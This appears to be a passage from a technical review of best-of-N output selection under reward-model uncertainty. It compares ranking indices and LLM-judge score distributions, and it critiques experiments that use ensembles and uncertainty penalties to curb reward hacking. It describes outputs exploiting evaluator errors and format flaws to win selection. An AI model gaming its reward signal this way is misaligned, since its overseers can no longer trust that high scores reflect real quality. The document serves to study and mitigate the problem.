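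An ensemble of reward models can roughly estimate the same probabilities, because each member's scores for the whole pool can serve as one draw. But with five members, the estimates can only be multiples of 20%.

If the joint belief is Gaussian, the pairwise probabilities have a formula:

P(i beats j) = Φ((muᵢ − muⱼ) / √(sigmaᵢ² + sigmaⱼ² − 2·rho·sigmaᵢ·sigmaⱼ))

Here rho is the correlation between the errors in the two estimates, and the square root is the standard deviation of the difference in reward. The expected rank follows directly:

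expected rank of i = 1 + the sum of P(j beats i) over all other candidates j

The chance of being best has no such simple formula for three or more candidates, so it takes simulation or numerical integration.

Let the pool again be A (2.0, 1.5), B (1.6, 0.5) and C (1.0, 0.1), where each pair is (mu, sigma) and the errors are independent:

| Candidate | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Expected rank | Chance of being best |
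|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 75% | 1.65 | 59% |
| B | 40% | – | 88% | 1.72 | 38% |
| C | 25% | 12% | – | 2.63 | 3% |

A comes first on every measure, though its lead in expected rank is small.

### Errors that all candidates share

Suppose the evaluator also overrates or underrates the whole pool by the same unknown amount, with standard deviation c. This adds c² to each candidate's variance and c² to the covariance of each pair, so the variance of a difference becomes

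(sigmaᵢ² + c²) + (sigmaⱼ² + c²) − 2c² = sigmaᵢ² + sigmaⱼ²

The shared error cancels, so all the numbers in the table stay the same, but the same error can change which output has the highest lower confidence bound.

The cancellation works only if the designer keeps track of the correlation. A designer who treats the enlarged uncertainties as independent will calculate that A beats B 54% of the time instead of 60%, and that B beats C 56% of the time instead of 88%. An error that affects only some candidates, such as a bias toward outputs with bullet points, cancels when those candidates are compared with each other but not when they are compared with the rest.

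### Why pairwise majorities follow the means

In the Gaussian formula, the probability that candidate i beats candidate j is above 50% exactly when muᵢ is larger than muⱼ. The sigmas and the correlation affect only how far it is from 50%. The candidate with the highest mu is therefore more likely than not to beat each of the others, so choosing by pairwise majorities gives the same result as maximizing expected reward.

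Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, illustrate this with two treatments. The first has a mean effect of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first wins 59% of the time, although its 95% interval, from −3.42 to 4.42, contains all of the second's. The first is also much more likely to have a very bad effect. They conclude that ranks have no major advantage over looking at the intervals themselves.

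### Expected rank depends on the pool

Expected rank uses the size of each win probability, so the precision of the estimates can change the order. Rücker and Schwarzer show this with ten diabetes treatments. Pioglitazone had a slightly better estimated effect than metformin, but its estimate was less precise. Metformin had the better expected rank (2.98 vs. 3.04) because it was more certain to beat the weaker treatments. Pioglitazone still had the higher chance of being best (23% vs. 15%).

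The same thing happens in the example pool after adding a second candidate like C, with the same mu and sigma and an independent error. A's expected rank becomes 1.91 and B's becomes 1.84, so B is now the choice, although neither A nor B has changed. B is more likely than A to beat a candidate with a reward near 1, and the pool now has two of those. Per-prompt standardization had a similar defect, but here the goal itself refers to the other candidates. A designer who doesn't care how many candidates in the pool are better than the chosen one has no reason to accept this dependence.

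In a large pool, individual candidates matter less. Henderson and Hartman (2025), in *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking*, replace a candidate's rank in the pool with its percentile in the whole population that the pool comes from. For Gaussian scores with error size s, the expected percentile is

Φ((r − m)·√(k / (2s² + tau²)))

Here k is the shrinkage factor. Substituting the formulas for mu and sigma gives Φ((mu − m) / √(tau² + sigma²)), the win-rate index. So when one model writes a large pool of outputs, ranking them by expected rank is nearly the same as ranking them by win rate against that model.

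Henderson and Hartman also estimate the prior differently. They choose the coefficients that predict each unit's average to minimize an estimate of the ranking error, whereas the usual method is to choose the coefficients that best fit the data. This improved the rankings in their simulations, and they expect the largest gains when precision varies a lot and the assumed model is somewhat wrong.

### How the chance of being best favours uncertainty

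Suppose four candidates each have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a fifth, W, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. All the errors are independent.

| | W | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chance of beating a given rival of the other kind | 44% | 56% |
| Expected rank | 3.23 | 2.94 |
| Chance of being best | 34% | 16% |

W has the lowest mean and loses to each rival more often than not, yet it is the most likely to be best. The other four are so similar that they split the remaining probability, while W can come out on top if its reward is unusually high. W also has a 46% chance of being the worst of the five. With 19 ordinary rivals instead of four, W's chance of being best is 27% and each rival's is less than 4%. Best-of-N pools often contain more than 20 outputs, so the rule could regularly select the output that the evaluator is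 least certain about.

With only two candidates this can't happen, because the chance of being best is then just the pairwise win probability.

*Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* (2013) advises against ranking treatments only by their probability of being best, because this can favour treatments with little evidence. *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments* (2017) adds that the treatment most likely to be best may be hardly better than the others. In its example, one clot-dissolving treatment had a 51.7% chance of being the most effective, although its estimated advantage over the next two was unlikely to matter to patients.

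Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, propose a test for ranking rules. A rule passes if it ranks the option with the higher mean first when two are equally uncertain, and the more certain option first when their means are equal. Ades and colleagues applied several rules to 25 hypothetical treatments, combining five means with five standard deviations. Both expected rank and the chance of being best failed. Expected rank fails because uncertainty helps a candidate that would otherwise lose most of its comparisons, as it does with win rate.

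The test assumes that the designer is averse to risk, so failing it is no objection for someone whose goal is the best chance of finding the top candidate. The practical difference also depends on which index is used. Ades and colleagues compared the rules on ten sets of treatments from British clinical guidelines, using each rule to select as many treatments as expected value would recommend. Expected rank selected the same treatments as expected value in all ten cases, and the chance of being best did so in six.

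Their own proposal subtracts the average shortfall below a reference treatment from the mean. This counts every shortfall twice, a mild form of risk aversion. If an option's mean advantage over the reference is 1, its index falls to half that at a standard deviation of 2.3 and to zero at 3.6. If the reference is an output with a known reward of 0, the index is 1.94 for A, 1.60 for B and 1.00 for C, so A still ranks first. Unlike the three probability indices, this one accounts for how bad a bad outcome would be.

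### The loss behind each index

Each of the probability rankings minimizes the average of some loss, a number that measures how bad a choice turns out to be once the true rewards are known. Kenney (2019), in *Consistency of Ranking Estimators*, classifies ranking methods by the loss they minimize. Ades and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that nobody has proposed a theory in which the probability rankings would be optimal for decisions. A designer still has to judge whether the loss that a ranking minimizes is worth caring about.

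| Rule | Loss that it minimizes on average |
|---|---|
| Highest posterior mean | Reward lost by not choosing the best candidate |
| Pairwise majorities, if they don't cycle | Number of pairs in the wrong order, when ranking the whole pool |
| Best expected rank | Number of candidates that are better than the chosen one |
| Highest chance of being best | 1 if the chosen candidate isn't the best, and 0 if it is |

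For a ranking of the whole pool, Henderson and Hartman show that expected ranks also minimize the squared difference between estimated and true ranks.

Kenney's introduction associates expected rank with the number of misordered pairs, but ranking by expected rank doesn't always minimize that number. In the pool with two candidates like C, expected rank puts B ahead of A. Since A beats B 60% of the time, putting A first leaves fewer misordered pairs on average.

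The last three losses depend only on the order of the true rewards. Like quantiles, these rules therefore make the same choice if rewards are rescaled in a way that preserves their order, but they also ignore how large a shortfall in reward is. All three choose the earlier output D over E despite D's 5% risk of a reward of −100, because D is better the other 95% of the time.

### When pairwise majorities form a cycle

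With skewed beliefs, majorities no longer have to follow the means, and they can even go in a circle. Nontransitive dice are the classic example. Suppose the beliefs about three candidates match these dice, and the errors are independent:

| Candidate | Faces of the die | Mean | Expected rank | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | 3.5 | 2.11 | 24% |
| Green | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 3.5 | 2.00 | 42% |
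| Blue | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.5 | 1.89 | 35% |

Red beats Green if Red rolls a 6, or if Red rolls a 3 and Green rolls a 2. The probability is 1/6 + 5/6 · 1/2 = 7/12, or 58%. Green beats Blue if Green rolls a 5, or if Green rolls a 2 and Blue rolls a 1, which is also 58%. Blue beats Red 69% of the time, since Red wins only when it rolls a 6 or Blue rolls a 1. Each candidate therefore loses to one of the others more often than not, so pairwise majorities can't identify a winner.

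Each candidate here has one true reward, and the cycle comes entirely from uncertainty about those rewards. Circular preferences are different because no set of rewards can represent them.

Unlike pairwise wins, expected rank can't cycle, because it gives each candidate a single number. It chooses Blue, which beats Red by a wider margin than it loses to Green. But if the designer removes Red from the pool, it chooses Green, which beats Blue. The chance of being best selects Green even with Red in the pool, and expected reward is the same for all three.

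### Score distributions from language-model judges

Many systems use a language model as the evaluator and ask it to write a score, for example from 1 to 9. Before writing the score, the model assigns a probability to each possible number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests ways of using these probabilities to decide which of two responses is better.

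They compared eight methods with two judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The test data were 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges all agreed. A correct choice scored 1 and a tie scored 0.5. The table shows the accuracy of six methods when the judge gave its score without first writing out its reasoning:

| Method | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, MT-Bench |
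|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode (most probable score) | 84.0% | 80.5% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| Median | 84.6% | 80.2% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| First percentile | 84.3% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4% | 83.4% | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| Probability of superiority | 87.8% | 83.3% | 78.9% | 81.4% |

The risk-averse mean is the mean score minus a measure of spread that counts only scores below the mean. The probability of superiority, the pairwise index, is the chance that a score drawn for the first response is higher than one drawn independently for the second, minus the chance that it is lower.

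The large differences in the table come mostly from ties. The mode, the median and the first percentile are whole numbers, so two responses often get the same value. With Llama, the mode produced a tie on 35% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was right on 69% of those. On pairs without a tie, the whole-number methods were about as accurate as the mean. When Wang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 99, the accuracy of Llama's median rose to 76.5% on RewardBench and 80.1% on MT-Bench.

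Once ties are accounted for, the choice of index makes little difference. The risk-averse mean scored at most 0.6 points higher than the ordinary mean, and it scored lower in one of the four columns. The probability of superiority was within 0.4 points of the mean in every column. These results weakly support risk aversion and give no reason to prefer pairwise probabilities to means.

Cycles were also rare on MT-Bench, where the probability of superiority produced them in at most 0.6% of groups of three responses. They were much more common when the judge saw two responses side by side and named the better one. When Wang and colleagues took the judge's most probable verdict for each order of presentation and combined the two, cycles appeared in 2% to 3% of groups with GPT-4o and 22% to 23% with Llama. Averaging the verdict probabilities over both orders before choosing a verdict reduced these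 rates to less than 1% with GPT-4o and 2% to 4% with Llama.

A judge's score probabilities describe which number the model might write. Their spread is not a posterior for true reward, because a model that is consistently wrong about some kind of answer can still be almost certain of what to write. Some of the spread is also unrelated to quality. On the scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o with written reasoning gave an average probability of 3.6% to each multiple of 5 and 0.2% to each number adjacent to a multiple of 5. Asking Llama to reason first reduced the average spread on RewardBench from 0.101 to 0.060 of the scale, but it also reduced the accuracy of the mean score from 79.3% to 72.7%, so the narrower distribution was not a sign of better knowledge.

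Both judges date from 2024 and are well behind current models, so these accuracies are a poor guide to what a designer would get today. The problem with ties will affect any judge whose scores take only a few values, however new the model is.

### Pooling the distributions of several judges

A newer study combines the score distributions of six small language models. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, published in October 2026, train a small network to give each judge a weight for each example. The pooled probability of a score is proportional to

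exp[(1/T) · the sum over judges of weight · log(the judge's probability for that score)]

with T = 0.7. The final index is the mean of the pooled distribution, so the method still ranks outputs by an estimate of expected reward. The judges' uncertainty affects only how much each of them contributes.

Suppose one judge assigns a 90% probability to a score of 4 and 10% to a score of 2, while another assigns 40% and 60% to the same scores. Their means are 3.8 and 2.8, which average 3.3. With equal weights, the formula gives 3.56, because the more confident judge has more influence. This helps only if more confident judges are right more often.

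Liu and colleagues measured how well the scores matched the order of human ratings, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement. Over ten combinations of dataset and score range, JudgeMoE averaged 0.383, compared with 0.304 for a pool with equal weights. The best single judge for each combination and a pool with fixed, unequal weights both averaged 0.341, and JudgeMoE's lead over them could have been due to chance. Over 16 combinations, including the original ten, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge in 12, with an average lead of 0.039 across all 16, but its lead over the fixed pool was still uncertain.

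Most of the useful information was in each judge's most probable score and mean score. Using only these gave 0.367, and adding other summaries of the probabilities raised this to 0.378, a difference that could be due to chance.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes, with an average error correlation of 0.78, and pooling can't remove an error that all the judges make about one output. A bad judge can also make the pooled scores worse. On a translation task scored from 1 to 5, the full method's correlation was only 0.04, but it rose to 0.16 after Liu and colleagues kept only the two best judges and retrained. They caution that their tests don't establish whether the judges' score probabilities are calibrated. The tests also compare outputs across a whole dataset rather than choosing one output for a single prompt.

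### The answer most likely to win best-of-N

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) uses a probability of winning without estimating the evaluator's uncertainty. The method applies to tasks with a definite final answer, where several outputs can reach the same one. On such tasks, best-of-N depends partly on luck, because another set of N outputs might produce a different winner. In one test, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being right on about 175 of 500 math problems. The method therefore looks for the answer that would win most often if the system repeated best-of-N.

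Generating many new pools would be expensive, so they reuse the one they have. The method draws m outputs at random from the N candidates, allowing repeats, and notes the final answer of the highest-scoring one. It does this thousands of times and returns the answer that wins most often. The result can also be calculated directly. If there are no ties, the candidate with the i-th highest score wins a draw with probability

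((N − i + 1)/N)^m − ((N − i)/N)^m

Suppose N = 9 and m = 3. The highest-scoring candidate gives the answer 12, the next two give 15, and the other six give 10. The top candidate wins 29.8% of the draws, the next two win 23.2% and 17.4%, and the other six together win 29.6%. Best-of-N returns 12, a simple majority vote returns 10, and Majority of the Bests returns 15, which wins 40.6% of the draws.

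m must be well below N. With m = N, the top-scoring candidate appears in at least 63% of the draws and wins every time it appears, so the method always agrees with best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues either set m to √N or chose it automatically by finding the value at which the distribution of winners is most stable, and both worked about equally well.

The method beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 tested combinations of three language models, two reward models and five sets of questions. The table shows accuracy with N = 128 and an automatically chosen m. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all outputs that give the same answer.

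| Questions, language model and reward model | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted voting | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math, Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Competition math, Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| Chemistry, Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| Common-sense questions, Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

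Weighted voting does just as well in the first row, so the gain there comes from counting repeated answers rather than from this way of counting them.

The probability in this method is the chance of winning another round of best-of-N with the same reward model, which is different from the chance of having the highest true reward. If the reward model reliably scores a wrong answer highest, that answer wins most of the draws and the method returns it. Rakhsha and colleagues found the largest gains on questions where the language model and the reward model were good enough to make the right answer the most frequent winner of best-of-N, but not to make it win every time.

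A designer with a real belief about which answer is right could use that instead. If exactly one answer in the pool is correct, an answer's chance of being best equals its chance of being correct, which is also its expected reward, so uncertainty no longer earns a bonus. The designer has to add up the probabilities by answer, because outputs that share a final answer are right or wrong together.

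## Experiments with uncertainty penalties in best-of-N selection

Most experiments on uncertainty in best-of-N selection have tested subtracting a penalty from each output's score. The earliest used ensembles of very small reward models, and a later one measured how unfamiliar each output was to a single reward model. In these experiments, a penalty could prevent much of the decline in output quality at large N. It is less clear why the penalty works, because averaging several scores or discarding badly formatted answers can have a similar effect.

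### Averages, minimums and variance penalties

To observe reward hacking, researchers need the true reward of thousands of outputs per prompt, far more than people can rate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment, a design they took from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They labelled pairs of outputs with this "gold" model and trained much smaller proxy models on the labels. They then used the proxies to select outputs and the gold model to score the selections.

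A Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated up to 12,500 answers (N) to each of 1,000 prompts. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and learned from comparisons on 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, but with different random starting weights in the output layer and the data in a different order. Coste and colleagues ran one version of the experiment with all labels correct and another with 25% of them flipped to imitate disagreement between human judges.

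The experiments compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus 0.5 times the variance. The last is the index for exponential utility with gamma = 1, if we treat the variance between the five scores as the variance of the belief.

With 44-million-parameter proxies and correct labels, all three rules ended about 30% above the average single proxy in gold score. With 25% wrong labels they ended about 75% above it. In that case the gold score of the mean declined at large N, while the minimum and the variance penalty showed no decline. But a percentage gain in a learned reward depends on where the scale has its zero. Win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the ensemble's choice got a higher gold score than a single proxy's choice, at N = 12,500 and with 25% wrong labels:

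| Parameters per proxy | Mean of five scores | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |

Most of the gain comes from averaging, which does not penalize uncertainty. The penalty adds 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, selecting by the minimum score reached 58.3%, practically the same as the other two methods.

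Coste and colleagues found that four or five ensemble members were enough and that most reasonable penalty coefficients worked. They also found that a proxy's loss on held-out comparisons didn't predict whether it was vulnerable to reward hacking. In one set of five proxies, only the one with the highest loss showed no decline in gold score. With correct labels, they had trouble producing a clear decline even at N = 12,500, so the best evidence for the penalty comes from the experiments with noisy labels.

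Their results were different for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to raise the score. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Without an ensemble, that second penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. Reinforcement learning can reach outputs the original model would almost never write, so it puts more pressure on the evaluator than best-of-N does.

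### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors on which they differ. Suppose each model in an ensemble has a shared error and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the total error from 1.41 to 1.10, but adding more models can't bring it below 1. The spread between the models is about 1 whether the shared error on an output is 0 or 3, so a penalty on that spread can't correct for the shared error.

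Eisenstein and colleagues tested ways to make the errors of an ensemble's reward models less alike, both in reranking outputs and in reinforcement learning. They varied the random seed either in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, or only in the final training on comparisons. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalized better, and both kinds did better than a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member. Using different pretraining seeds takes a lot of compute, since a designer has to train several language models from the beginning.

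*Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, a related paper by the same group, showed that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data can score a language model's outputs very differently. Best-of-N makes this worse by favoring outputs on which the models disagree. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and each of two reward models has an independent error with the same standard deviation. The first model gives its top choice from 100 outputs a score of about 3.5, half of which is error. The second model gives the same output about 1.8. The models disagree more about this output than they would about an average one, which is why ensembles help. If they shared the same error, both would give the output about 3.5.

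*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of this result. As an ensemble grows, the language model that maximizes the ensemble's average score approaches the one that is optimal for the members' mean reward. This is the right target if the members are unbiased, but enlarging the ensemble does not remove a bias they share.

### A penalty without an ensemble

Adding members to an ensemble changes both the score and the estimate of its uncertainty, so it is hard to tell which change helped. The Bayesian reward model of Yang and colleagues separates the two effects because its mean estimate is the ordinary score of a single reward model. The uncertainty can therefore affect the choice only through the penalty.

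They used nearly the same test as Coste and colleagues: a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and 1,000 prompts with 12,500 outputs each. The proxy had 70 million parameters, and they describe no deliberate label noise. When they selected outputs by the ordinary score, the gold reward declined at large N. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the score gave considerably better results. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at smaller N.

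This is better evidence for a penalty than the ensemble results are, but it doesn't show which penalty is right. Penalizing the variance and penalizing the standard deviation serve different goals, and they rank candidates differently when the uncertainties vary a lot. They performed similarly here, which suggests that either was enough to exclude the worst outputs in these pools. Yang and colleagues plot results for several coefficients but don't describe choosing one on separate prompts.

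They also applied the method to each member of an ensemble, which improved on the ensemble alone. For k members with standard deviations sigma₁ to sigma_k, they used

standard deviation of the average = √(sigma₁² + … + sigma_k²) / k

With five members that each have a standard deviation of 1, this gives 0.45. The formula assumes that the members' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models that share pretraining and data. It also ignores how much the members' scores differ. The combined uncertainty is therefore probably too small, though a larger coefficient can compensate if the uncertainty is underestimated by the same factor for every output.

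All these proxy reward models are very small by 2026 standards. With stronger reward models, the decline sometimes does not occur, as the large gains with Skywork scores showed, and an uncertainty penalty then has less to prevent.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Scoring each output with five reward models takes five times as much compute as using one. Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, instead adds one small network to a single reward model. The reward model's first ten layers turn each output into a list of numbers, its features. The small network learns to predict these features for answers that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes to up to 5,000 training problems from GSM8K. This training needs no ratings and includes wrong answers. The network's squared error on a new output serves as the uncertainty.

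The predictor has to reproduce the reward model's features well, but it becomes less useful if it does so too well. When Yu and colleagues gave it the same architecture as the reward model, its average error on the features fell by about half, from 0.24–0.28 to 0.13, but accuracy at the largest N also fell, from 81.3–82.2% to 78.4–80.2%. If a predictor reproduces the features of strange outputs as well as those of ordinary ones, its error can't be used to tell them apart.

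The features also have to be meaningful. An older technique, random network distillation, trains the predictor to copy a network with random weights. The table compares the two kinds of feature on GSM8K, using an OASST reward model:

| λ | Implied beta | Best accuracy at any N, reward-model features | Accuracy at N = 512, reward-model features | Accuracy at N = 512, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
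| 0 (score only) | 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 (penalty only) | – | 81.3% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The paper's written formula subtracts λ times the uncertainty from the full score, but the tests evidently gave the score a weight of 1 − λ, so the implied beta is λ/(1 − λ). The appendix gives λ for the main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main GSM8K result, 81.1% at N = 512, fits 0.8 and is far above the 72.5% for 0.2. At λ = 0.8 the implied beta is 4, so using 0.8 in the written formula would apply a fifth of the penalty that seems to have produced the result.

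Of the six weights, 0.8 also performed best on the benchmark used for the main result, so that result may be slightly optimistic. The bias is probably small, because all the weights from 0.6 to 1.0 gave final results within 1.2 points of each other.

The main experiments used N from 1 to 512 on GSM8K, on the competition problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which covers many kinds of reasoning. The predictor saw only GSM8K problems in training:

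| Ranking by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination performs best, and the penalty prevents most of the decline. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% gain in accuracy over the score alone, but they compare the combination at its best N with the score at N = 512. When both use N = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or 13%.

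The paper also proves that an uncertainty penalty helps in a simplified model. Each output is a list of Gaussian numbers, only some of which affect true reward. The reward model weighs those correctly but also responds to the irrelevant ones, and the predictor's error measures how large these are. If the relevant and irrelevant parts of the score are uncorrelated and have equal variance, plain best-of-N achieves 71% of the possible improvement at every N. With a suitable penalty, the share approaches 100% as N grows. The theorem shows that the penalty removes noise from irrelevant numbers, but it doesn't explain the collapse on BigBench-Hard, because the true reward of plain best-of-N never declines under these assumptions.

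### Why the penalty alone did better on harder tasks

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ranking by the penalty alone beat the combination. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being less reliable on problems harder than those it was trained on. The BigBench-Hard results support this explanation. When the score alone picks from 512 outputs, accuracy is 1.7%, so a very high score is strong evidence of a wrong answer, and giving it any positive weight makes the choice worse. Tuning λ on BigBench-Hard itself would have led to a value near 1.

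That explains why the combination lost, but not why the penalty alone did better than picking an output at random. All three rules give the same accuracy at N = 1, so apart from sampling error, a single draw can't be right more often than the lowest of their three peak accuracies. On BigBench-Hard, a single draw is therefore right at most about 17.3% of the time, well below the penalty's 22.1% at N = 512. This means typical outputs were right more often than unusual ones, even on tasks unlike those the predictor had seen.

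One possible reason is that typical answers contain typical reasoning. Another is that they follow the required format. Under the GSM8K prompt, the model must put the final number after a special mark so that a program can find it. Yu and colleagues write that on easier problems most outputs contain the right answer but some break the format, and that the penalty filters out the ones that break it. In one of their examples, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs was a long explanation that lacked the mark and gave a wrong answer. The combined index moved it to 996th place. For another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first.

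The 1.7% accuracy also suggests a format problem, in which the reward model gives higher scores to outputs from which the grading program can't extract an answer. Many BigBench-Hard questions have only a few possible answers, so random guessing would be more accurate than that. Length may contribute, because the reward model tended to prefer long answers and generation stopped at 1,024 tokens (word fragments) on the harder benchmarks. An answer that reached the limit before its conclusion would count as wrong.

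Format compliance could therefore account for much of the penalty's advantage, and on BigBench-Hard perhaps nearly all of it. It is less likely to explain the whole advantage on GSM8K, where adding the score to the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 from 80.3% to 81.1%. The weaker results with random features don't rule out this explanation, because a reward model's features can include the format. Removing every output without a readable final answer and comparing the selection rules again would be a simple test. If plain best-of-N did just as well on the remaining outputs, a format check could replace the second network.

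### How accurate the uncertainty estimates are

A penalty can fail because the rule is wrong or because the uncertainty estimates are poor. *RewardUQ* tests only the estimates, comparing four methods of producing them: an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble that adapts the language model's own layers, a method that randomly switches off parts of one network, and a Bayesian final layer. It tests them on pairs from RewardBench, using underlying models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

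Each method gives every output an interval for its reward. A prediction about a pair counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. A good evaluator is confident about many of the pairs it gets right and few of those it gets wrong. *RewardUQ* combines the two in one number:

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2·F) − CF / (F + 0.2·T)

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. Suppose an evaluator gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, four of them confidently. Its ranking score is 40/84 − 4/36, or 0.37.

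The Bayesian final layer performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better on one of the three training sets. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. *RewardUQ* concludes from this that most earlier studies could have used better uncertainty estimates. Larger models brought diminishing returns, apparently because they were more overconfident.

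Calibration looked good. For two representative models, the average gap between predicted and observed preference probabilities was below 0.1, and the error of the interval bounds was below 0.01. A low bound error is easy to achieve because it counts only bounds on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so an evaluator that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would have an error of zero. *RewardUQ* also discarded settings with poor calibration on validation data before comparing the methods.

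These tests use ordinary pairs, but best-of-N depends on the few highest scores in a large pool. An evaluator can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about the outputs it scores highest. *RewardUQ* doesn't test selection, so it is still unknown whether a higher ranking score leads to better choices.

### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build intervals with a guarantee. Their reward model learns from human ratings and predicts quantiles for each output's rating, such as the 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles. They use the median as the score. The bins between neighbouring quantiles should each have the same chance of containing the rating.

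The next step, conformal prediction, corrects the intervals using ratings held out from the model's training. For each held-out output, the method counts how many adjacent bins it needs to cover the actual rating, always taking the narrowest run of that length. If seven bins are enough for 90% of the held-out outputs, the interval for each new output is its narrowest run of seven bins. This interval contains the rating at least 90% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as new outputs are like the held-out ones.

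In a pool of 100 outputs, about ten ratings may fall outside their 90% intervals. The outputs whose scores are much too high are the most likely to win, so coverage for winners can be far below the 90% expected for held-out outputs. A designer could restore 90% coverage by running best-of-N on many held-out prompts and calibrating on the winners alone, but that calibration would apply only to the same selection rule and N.

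The interval has to cover a person's rating, so its width reflects both epistemic uncertainty and disagreement between raters that more data couldn't remove.

Pan and colleagues tested how well the widths identify reliable scores. For each method they kept the half of the test outputs with the lowest uncertainty and measured the squared error of the scores on that half:

| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
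|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The widths are clearly informative, but each method chooses which half of the outputs to keep, and some halves are easier to predict. On UltraFeedback, the reported figures imply that the ratings had a variance of about 3.4 in the random half and 1.9 in the half that the new method kept, so part of the lower error comes from keeping outputs whose ratings vary less.

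Pan and colleagues propose using the intervals in reinforcement learning by shrinking each score toward the group average, with the same shrinkage factor as for a posterior mean. Their conversion from interval width to noise appears to double the standard deviation. A 90% interval for a Gaussian is 3.29 standard deviations wide, and their formula divides this width by 1.645, which gives two standard deviations instead of one. If the true rewards and the noise both have a variance of 1, the factor is then 0.2 when it should be 0.5. They report less reward hacking in the abstract, but their experiments measure only prediction and don't test best-of-N. They leave tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

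### Leaving the score alone

A designer can also reduce reward hacking without changing any score. Soft best-of-N picks an output at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). If outputs A, B and C score 2.0, 1.6 and 1.0, a temperature of 0.2 picks A 88% of the time, B 12% and C less than 1%. At a temperature of 1, the shares are 49%, 33% and 18%. This limits how often an overrated output wins, but the rule uses only the scores, which don't show which output is overrated. A would have the same probability if its score were exact.

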